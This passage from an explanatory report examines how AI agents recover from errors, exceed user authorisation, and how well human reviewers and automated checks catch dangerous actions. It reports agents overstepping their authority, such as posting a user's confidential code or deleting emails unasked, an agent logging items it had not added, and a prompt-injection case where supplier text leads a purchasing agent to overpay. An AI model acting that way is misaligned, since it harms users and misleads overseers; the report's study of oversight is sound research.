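Coding agents seem to correct their own errors at least as well. *LH-Bench* (2026) counted 590 errors in 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into working code, 70% of which the agents corrected. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If an agent corrects 70% of its errors before they matter, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.3%, and the agent can run more than three times as long with the same expected number of uncorrected errors.

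Whether an agent recovers from an error depends heavily on whether it gets a clear signal. In *LH-Bench*, agents corrected more than 85% of errors when the software reported exactly what was wrong, as a compiler does, and 17% when the error signal was ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues saw error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

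Some errors give no signal. If a phone company's agent turns on roaming for the wrong customer line, the system reports success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 such errors, in which an agent had wrongly changed a record or setting, and had 12 models continue from the moment after each error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its attempts, and most of the others did so in 1% or less. On customer-service tasks, full recovery included telling the customer. Telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, hardly helped. The best model reached 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

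These rates include some errors that nobody could have repaired. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 had no possible fix with the tools available, and they could not determine whether another 57 did. In a separate analysis of one group of tasks, they looked for the point when repair became impossible. In all nine cases where they found it, that point was the error itself, so a check even one step later would have been too late.

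A finished task can also hide the damage. Of 84 continuations that completed the assigned task in a simulated set of everyday apps, 40 left the original error in place, and some of those left a duplicate payment. A company that measures its agents by completed tasks would have counted all 84 as successes.

Dokme and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models, which lag behind the best commercial ones, and the models usually had to continue from another model's work. Even so, the gap between 16% and the 52% to 70% in the other studies is too wide for the models alone to explain. It is consistent with the difference in the errors, since a wrong click is visible on the screen, unlike a wrong setting.

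If agents fix visible errors but miss those that give no warning, the remaining errors are rarer but worse on average. Self-correction therefore lowers expected harm by less than the recovery rates imply. A developer's review adds little if it covers only what the agent could have noticed itself. It matters more for errors such as a command that runs on the wrong server without an error message.

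### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can also competently do something nobody asked it to do. A user might ask which emails to delete, and the agent might delete them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They started from 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the cause but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum from the user's account.

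Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The study tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across these combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of everyday work (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material they were reading (17.6%).

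The agents were not much more careful when more was at stake. Zhang and colleagues made pairs of tasks in which overstepping either did or did not directly harm safety or privacy. The agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% when it caused such harm and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. If this holds in general, a company that widens an agent's permissions cannot count on the agent to become more cautious, and expected harm grows in proportion to the damage the permissions allow.

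Overstepping also weakens the argument that high autonomy is acceptable when the agent has only been given a small job. If a developer asks an agent to repair only the test system, but its credentials also give access to the live one, the worst outcome depends on those credentials rather than on the request.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning level and subject of the task, which is some evidence that contact with a person reduces overstepping. But the agents decided when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also refused every improper proposal and did not tire of answering, as a real person might.

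The 19.2% figure is a rate per task, and the researchers designed the tasks around known temptations, deliberately leaving the unauthorised route open where a company might have blocked it. It is therefore unsuitable as the error rate in the formula. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher for long jobs, because each run was limited to five minutes and a longer job gives an agent more chances to overstep.

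Failure rates from a single benchmark are unreliable, because a model that looks safe on one test may look dangerous on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

### Risk and autonomy in everyday use

To examine ordinary use, Anthropic's February 2026 study sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions) by agents its customers had built. Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10, one for risk (how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong) and one for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

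Most actions were low-risk, and few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. One group scored high on both, with 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These agents were planting hidden code to steal access keys, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes thought a person was involved when no one was.

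Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of runs that include one could be larger. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are surely concentrated in some runs. A coding agent may edit files all day without taking one, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply. Sampling by action also gives extra weight to coding agents, which make many small edits.

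A risk score describes how bad a mistake would be but not how likely it is, so it does not measure expected harm. Anthropic also did not count actual mistakes or damage. The records cover only single actions, so they contain no information about how errors spread or how long they go unnoticed.

The low numbers also can't be used to predict what would happen if people gave agents more autonomy, because people decide how much autonomy to give based on the risk. A company might have one agent that works on a copy of the login service without approvals, and another that works on the live customer database and needs approval for every command. A survey of this company would find high autonomy only where risk is low. If the company then stopped requiring approvals on the live database, expected harm would rise, but nobody could estimate from the survey by how much.

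Task difficulty could mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If agents with less human involvement made more errors, the difficulty of their tasks might fully explain the difference. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign levels of review at random and measure the resulting harm.

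## Whether risk outruns usefulness

An experiment of that kind could show how much expected harm each step of autonomy adds. Testing the second premise would also require measuring how much usefulness each step adds.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the last step towards full autonomy is not worth its risks. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides.

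| Level | What the model decides | The login fault |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | The model explains the error message |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model classes the fault as a bug and sends it to the right queue |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | The model picks the log search and fills in the time range |
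| Multi-step agent | Which of the existing tools to use, in what order, and when to stop | The agent searches, edits and tests with the tools the developer supplied |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | The agent writes its own script to repair the sessions and runs it |

These levels do not depend on what a person does, unlike the five roles that Feng and colleagues describe. The login agent reaches the top level of the table once it writes and runs a script, even if the developer approved the script first. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully autonomous system as one that makes decisions and carries them out without human approval, which is closer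 to the ordinary meaning. On that definition, an agent with only fixed tools could be fully autonomous.

To compare benefits with risks, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product pages, industry surveys and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values. They conclude that higher levels of autonomy increase the risk for nine of these values, including accuracy, safety, security and privacy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expect both risks and benefits to grow.

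Accuracy belongs to the first group. A person can easily check and correct a simple processor's factual errors, but in a multi-step agent, errors build on each other and become harder to identify. A fully autonomous agent might act on an entirely fictional situation. Efficiency belongs to the second group. An accurate agent can take over more kinds of task as its level of autonomy rises, but when errors cascade, tracing them can use up the time the agent saved.

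Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They recommend partly autonomous systems, which keep some human control, as the better balance of benefit and risk.

### What a list of rising risks can establish

The list gives the direction of each change but not its size. Suppose moving from a multi-step agent to a fully autonomous one adds an hour of expected harm under each of the nine values and saves 30 hours of work. The added harm totals nine hours, so the move is still worth making. If it also adds a small chance of a data leak that would waste many thousands of hours, that risk alone could outweigh the benefits. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures, so their comparison is consistent with either case.

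The five levels also have no measured distance between them, so we can't claim that harm accelerates from level to level. Spacing the levels differently could straighten a curve that bends upwards. We can still judge a particular step, because that depends only on the harm and usefulness it adds.

The way Mitchell and colleagues sort the values also leans towards risk. They place accuracy and flexibility among the nine values where only the risk rises, yet they write that autonomy makes an accurate system more useful, and that systems at higher levels may connect with more systems, which can save users time. They also find no clear benefit of full autonomy, although their detailed table lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of the top level.

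They do have one argument that doesn't depend on measurements. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from, say, contacting outsiders. At the last level, an agent can write new code, which could create a breach that no developer foresaw. If the possible harm is unlimited and the benefit is limited, the last level isn't worth the risk, whatever the exact figures.

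However, developers can also limit what new code can reach. A sandbox without network access keeps any script from reaching the network, including one the agent wrote a minute ago, unless the script escapes. The argument is therefore mainly about permissions and how well the software enforces them. It gives little reason to object to an agent that writes and runs its own code in a secure sandbox while the developer is asleep.

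Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The check was a tiny burden compared with the harm it may have prevented, so the case for human review was overwhelming. Few of an agent's actions could do nearly as much harm relative to the effort of checking them.

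### A model of the trade-off

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn the trade-off into a formula:

cost per action = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *ba*).

Here *a* is the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any errors spread. The strength of propagation, *b*, sets how much more harmful each unreviewed action becomes as the unreviewed share grows. (The letters do not carry over from the formulas for error rates.)

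If a company leaves slightly more actions unreviewed, it saves *c* on each and adds *h*(1 + 2*ba*) in harm. The 2 is there because each extra unreviewed action does harm itself and also makes the other unreviewed actions more harmful. The total cost is lowest where the saving equals the added harm, which gives

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*bh*).

The company should review everything if the result is below 0 and nothing if it is above 1. The table uses a review cost of 1 and *b* = 1.5.

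| Harm per unreviewed action (*h*) | Best unreviewed share | Cost at that share | Cost if people review everything | Cost if people review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Darapaneni and colleagues work out the two middle cases. They describe the harm in the first of these as a third of the review cost, but an exact third would give 67%. They also write that some autonomy, but not full autonomy, is worthwhile when *h* is below the cost of a review, and that none is worthwhile once *h* exceeds it. The first row is an exception, because with *b* at 1.5, full autonomy has the lowest cost whenever *h* is at most a quarter of the review cost.

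Finding the exact best share of actions to review often makes little difference. At a harm of 0.3, the best share costs only 3% less than reviewing nothing, and at 0.8 it costs about 1% less than reviewing everything. Partial review has its largest advantage at a harm of 0.4, where reviewing half of the actions costs 15% less than reviewing all or none of them.

The middle course also depends entirely on *b*. If *b* is zero, the cost per action becomes *c* + (*h* − *c*)*a*, which is a straight line. The company should then review everything if *h* exceeds *c*, and nothing if it does not. The model therefore assumes there is a point beyond which more autonomy raises the cost, so it is not evidence that such a point exists.

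The evidence that one agent error leads to another is suggestive at best. Even if errors do spread, ordinary spread would only raise *h* and leave the line straight. For *b* to be above zero, an unreviewed action must do more harm when the actions around it are also unreviewed. That is plausible, since a developer who reviews one edit may notice a mistake in the edit before it.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and acknowledge that nobody has estimated its quantities. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each one as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and calculate *h* and *b* from the log. Anyone who tries this should choose the reviewed actions at random, because people tend to review the riskier ones.

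A middle course can make sense even without any spread, because actions differ in expected harm. Suppose that 95 of an agent's 100 actions carry an expected harm of 0.1 each, the other five carry 10 each, and each review still counts as a loss of 1. The total expected loss is 100 if every action is reviewed, 59.5 if none is, and 14.5 if only the five dangerous ones are. Reviewing five actions at random gives an average loss of about 61.5, which is worse than no review. In this example, which actions are reviewed matters much more than how many.

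### Reviewers who miss errors

The formula also assumes that a reviewer stops every error. The book does not include a catch rate, but the model is easy to extend. Let *s* be the share of errors that reviewers catch. A reviewed action then costs *c* for the review plus (1 − *s*)*h* for the harm that gets through, and an unreviewed action costs *h*. With *b* at zero, review pays only if

*sh* > *c*.

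If reviewers catch every error, review is worthwhile only when the expected harm per action outweighs the effort of one review. If they catch 13.6% of errors, the rate one experiment found among human reviewers, the expected harm has to be about 7.4 times as high. Suppose a review takes two minutes and the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong. Review is then worthwhile if the average error takes more than 3 hours and 20 minutes to fix with perfect reviewers, or more than about 24.5 hours with reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors.

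Spread makes weak reviewers more valuable, because each error they do catch prevents others. If the errors they miss spread like any others, the cost per action becomes

(1 − *a*)*c* + *uh*(1 + *bu*), with *u* = 1 − *s*(1 − *a*).

With *b* at 1.5 and a catch rate of 13.6%, partial review is best when *h* is between 1.84 and 2.05 review costs. Below that range no review is worthwhile, and above it reviewing everything is best. With perfect reviewers, the range for partial review runs from 0.25 to 1. As long as all actions are alike, a low catch rate therefore almost eliminates the cases in which partial review is best.

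Some companies have a quality target to meet instead of a total cost to minimise. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an agent's results that people must then review:

(target − agent's accuracy) / ((1 − agent's accuracy) × catch rate).

If an agent is right 55% of the time and the target is 80%, reviewers who catch and correct 65% of errors have to review at least 85% of the results. If they catch only 13.6%, even reviewing every result would raise accuracy to only 61%. To reach 80%, the company would need a better agent, better reviewers or a different kind of check.

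### Moving along the trade-off and shifting it

If the agent and its safeguards stay the same, as assumed so far, a company that drops approvals gains usefulness but accepts more expected harm. A better model, narrower permissions or a reliable backup reduces the expected harm at the same level of autonomy. For example, if restricting an agent to a copy of the company's database cuts *h* from 0.8 to 0.2, the best unreviewed share in the table rises from 8% to 100%.

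Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. One supplier's catalogue page contains text that instructs readers to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They ask what would change if the limit were 10,000 rupees and somebody checked the orders every day.

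At the original limit, each order could waste about 8,300 rupees, and 40 orders could waste about 333,000. Under the new rules, the agent might place two bad orders before anyone noticed, wasting at most 3,300 rupees. It may need more orders to buy the same goods, and the daily check takes some time, but the agent still places every order without asking, and the possible loss is a small fraction of what it was.

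The second premise can therefore hold for an agent this year but not for its replacement next year. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, both of which would shift the trade-off in favour of autonomy. A defender of the premise can reply that companies may give a safer agent larger tasks and wider permissions until *h* returns to its earlier value. The point at which more autonomy stops being worthwhile would then stay the same, although each increase in autonomy up to that point would produce more useful work.

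### When the agent chooses its own autonomy

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains from acting more autonomously cannot harm its overseer by doing so. At each step of their game, the agent has a planned action and decides whether to take it or ask first. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

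The theorem requires two assumptions:

- The game has a "potential function", a shared score that tracks both players' interests. If either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour, the shared score changes by exactly the same amount.
- Each player's welfare is the shared score plus a private part that their own behaviour cannot affect. The person's private part must not fall when the agent goes ahead instead of asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

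Suppose the agent stops asking before it restarts the test server, and its score rises by 3 points as a result. The private part of its score cannot have changed, so the shared part must have risen by 3. The private part of the person's score has not fallen, so the person gains at least 3 points too.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person identical rewards. Whatever benefits the agent then benefits the person by definition, but building an agent whose rewards match the person's is difficult. The second assumption can also fail in ordinary situations, such as when a developer learns how the code works by answering the agent's questions.

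The theorem also covers only cases in which the agent actually gains by going ahead. It does not cover an agent that wrongly expects to gain because it is confident about an incorrect server name. The person cannot prevent that mistake either, because they can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule deliberately to represent settings in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

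They also prove weaker versions of the guarantee. If each player's reward at every step can differ from a shared reward by up to κ, the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by going ahead, where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the person could lose up to 40 points. A single safety violation in Overman and Bayati's first experiment is penalized 50 points, so the guarantee is weak even when the rewards differ only slightly.

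In that experiment, a simulated agent crosses a grid on a route it learned before the researchers added lava. By trial and error, the agent learned when to ask and the overseer learned when to oversee. They ended up intervening about 28% of the time, and the agent no longer entered the lava. This worked even though the overseer didn't know the destination and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The second experiment used 144 scenarios with everyday tools, such as a smart lock that guests need to open, but a language model played the human. Both experiments support selective review, though neither tested whether people would learn to oversee at the right moments.

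### The cost of holding back

Too much review is also wasteful. In the table, an agent with a harm of 0.2 costs twice as much when people review everything as when they review nothing. For 10,000 actions at two minutes per review, requiring approval every time would waste about 167 hours, even after allowing for the harm it prevents. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this forgone saving as the cost to a company of legally required review that it would not otherwise choose.

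The burden of a review, *c*, should include the time the agent spends waiting. An approval request that stops an agent at 10.30 p.m. takes two minutes of a person's attention and loses a night of the agent's work, so the action has to be correspondingly more dangerous to justify the request. Counting the wait raises *c*, which raises the best share of actions to leave unreviewed.

Some of the benefits of autonomy are safety benefits. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that could defuse bombs, remove poisons or guide a blind person through busy staircases, where waiting for approval might be dangerous. They also report that some supporters of full autonomy hope powerful AI systems would offset human error and irrationality, or help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such systems. How much that control would reduce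 the benefits depends on how often the systems would have to wait for approval.

Darapaneni and colleagues also propose an upper limit on spending for human review and other checks on agents. They borrow it from Gordon and Loeb's work on information security, which found that under broad assumptions it never pays to spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. But the optimal spending in their own cost model can exceed this limit. If *b* is zero and reviewers are perfect, it is optimal to review every action even when the reviews cost 90% of the harm they prevent.

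### How guidance decides when a person must review

Guidance for companies generally specifies which kinds of action need human review, rather than seeking a single best share of actions to review. In its governance framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's actions. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. OpenAI took a similar approach with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

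This approach resembles reviewing only the five dangerous actions out of 100, including any that are irreversible. But someone has to recognise the dangerous actions in advance. A rule that allows restart commands on the test system will also allow the one with the wrong server name, unless the software checks which server the command would reach.

A common recommendation is to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. Azevedo calls one problem with this masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished results are right. A company that looked only at finished results might remove the reviewers, and then a third of the results would be wrong. The company needs to measure the agent's accuracy on uncorrected work.

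The European Union's AI Act also ties review to risk. For systems it classes as high-risk, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article does not require them to approve each action, but if a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for purposes such as policing and border control.

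Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause this bias. Regulation generally assumes that the people it holds responsible can foresee and control risks. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption may become increasingly unworkable for agents that choose their own means to a goal.

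Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes it apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by then will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

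## How many errors human reviewers catch

Laws and company rules that require human review reduce harm only if the reviewers stop errors. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of incoming errors that they stop, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they reject. A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every action.

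Approval rates are easier to measure, but they don't show how many harmful requests reviewers catch or how many harmless ones they reject. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful developer rejects all 20, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution. A careless developer rejects 3 harmful requests and 27 harmless ones, mostly because they would have used a different command. Both approve 97%. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the surest way to know is to insert harmful requests deliberately.

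### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic studied human review with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of the otherwise routine approval prompts displayed a clearly dangerous command. The command appeared only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

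The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated action check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked all but 6 of the commands that the testers blocked, and 800 more that they had approved.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The experiment's design adds more uncertainty. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. A developer whose customer database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt and knows which server is which. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The catch rate for this kind of error is probably higher than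 13.6% among developers at work, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

The experiment also tested only one kind of error, an obviously dangerous command. But a restart command with the wrong server name looks like any other restart command. Reviewers who miss obvious dangers would presumably miss more errors like this, unless they know the system well.

The decline over a session is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

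Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why auto mode would become the default for most of its customers. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told a conference audience weeks earlier that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection against bias. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated check, so we can't tell how many harmless commands either would have blocked. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if people concentrate better when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

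Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. Also, if the safety system flags more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower there, even if serious harm is just as common across all sessions.

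### Other experiments with human reviewers

Other researchers have measured higher catch rates, but in tests where errors were far more common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 actions each. Six of the 12 broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the prompt contains no sign of the violation. The 20 volunteers who saw ordinary prompts caught 45% of the unsafe actions and refused 8% of the harmless ones.

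People without a software background may do about as well on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. Only 12% of them stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The catch rate partly reflects personal preference, since some people would welcome the call.

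*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often programmers catch errors in an agent's finished code. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average reflects the choice of defects as much as the programmers' ability to catch them.

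In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. A reviewer therefore has to guess what kind of mistake to look for. In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they misread it.

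They were also usually confident in the code after failing to fix a hidden defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from earlier research, in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident in its security. A company therefore cannot find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

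Reviewing every step does not guarantee a correct result. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order, and a participant believed this although the basket contained only two. These results combine the agent's errors with the reviewers' misses, so they do not show what share of errors reviewers catch.

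| Study | Error the reviewer had to catch | How common errors were | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | One per session, among routine prompts | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Action that breaks the user's restriction | 6 of 12 actions | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Action beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | 6% |
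| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% | Not reported |

The rates of 39% to 60% are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work, where errors are rarer and people have less reason to expect them. The 13.6% rate may be too low for developers who know and care about the project. The studies also used different errors and different reviewers, so the difference in their rates cannot be attributed to rarity alone.

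### Lost or better-placed attention

Claude Code users approve almost every action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. A developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a catch rate, but it does show that users don't approve everything. A plan comes before the work, is written in ordinary language, and leaves the developer something to decide. An action prompt often shows one line of code, and the developer may have seen dozens like it that day.

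Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more, which may reflect a similar shift in attention. Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. New users start with settings that require approval, so they have less need to interrupt.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even they leave about 91% of runs uninterrupted. Many interruptions only give the agent missing information, and Anthropic did not measure how many stopped an error. The figures are therefore consistent with users directing their attention better, but also with users watching some runs closely and ignoring the rest.

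A direct test would involve planting the same errors for new and experienced users and comparing how many each group catches. Dissanayake and colleagues come closest to this, finding that programmers who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did. Skill in the programming language mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents.

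Some users have stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. At some point, 62% of users have either used this mode or told the product to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. In a session without prompts, even skilled users catch no errors at the approval stage.

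Approval prompts sometimes do not give reviewers enough information to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was involved in 80, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Even an attentive reviewer cannot catch a harmful instruction in the script without opening it.

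### Why reviewers miss errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this decline in users who keep clicking "approve". The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in the company's experiment fits this description. But even the testers who met the dangerous command early missed it about 83% of the time. If all testers had stayed that alert, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Fatigue within a session therefore explains only a small part of the misses, though some testers may already have had a habit of approving quickly.

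The rarity of errors is a separate problem. In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, they miss it more often if it seldom appears. Part of the reason is that a warning sign is weaker evidence when real danger is rare. Suppose 80% of dangerous commands look suspicious, but so do 5% of harmless ones. A suspicious-looking command is then dangerous 94% of the time if half of all commands are dangerous, but only 1.6% of the time if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, a developer who investigates suspicious commands will find nearly all of them harmless, and may reasonably start to investigate fewer. That can still be a serious mistake if the rare dangerous command wipes a database.

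A small result from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that success can quickly make people less careful. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Automation bias, or undue trust in a system's suggestions, can affect even reviewers who are neither tired nor bored. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. For example, if an agent writes "restarting the test server" but its command names the live server, a developer who reads the message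 first may take the command as confirmation and overlook the name.

Reviewers also need situation awareness, which means knowing what the agent has done so far and what state the system is in. A developer who was answering email while the agent worked may see a command to delete a folder without knowing that the agent had moved the only copy of a file there. Hossain and colleagues give some evidence that lack of context is a large part of why reviewers miss errors. Volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps.

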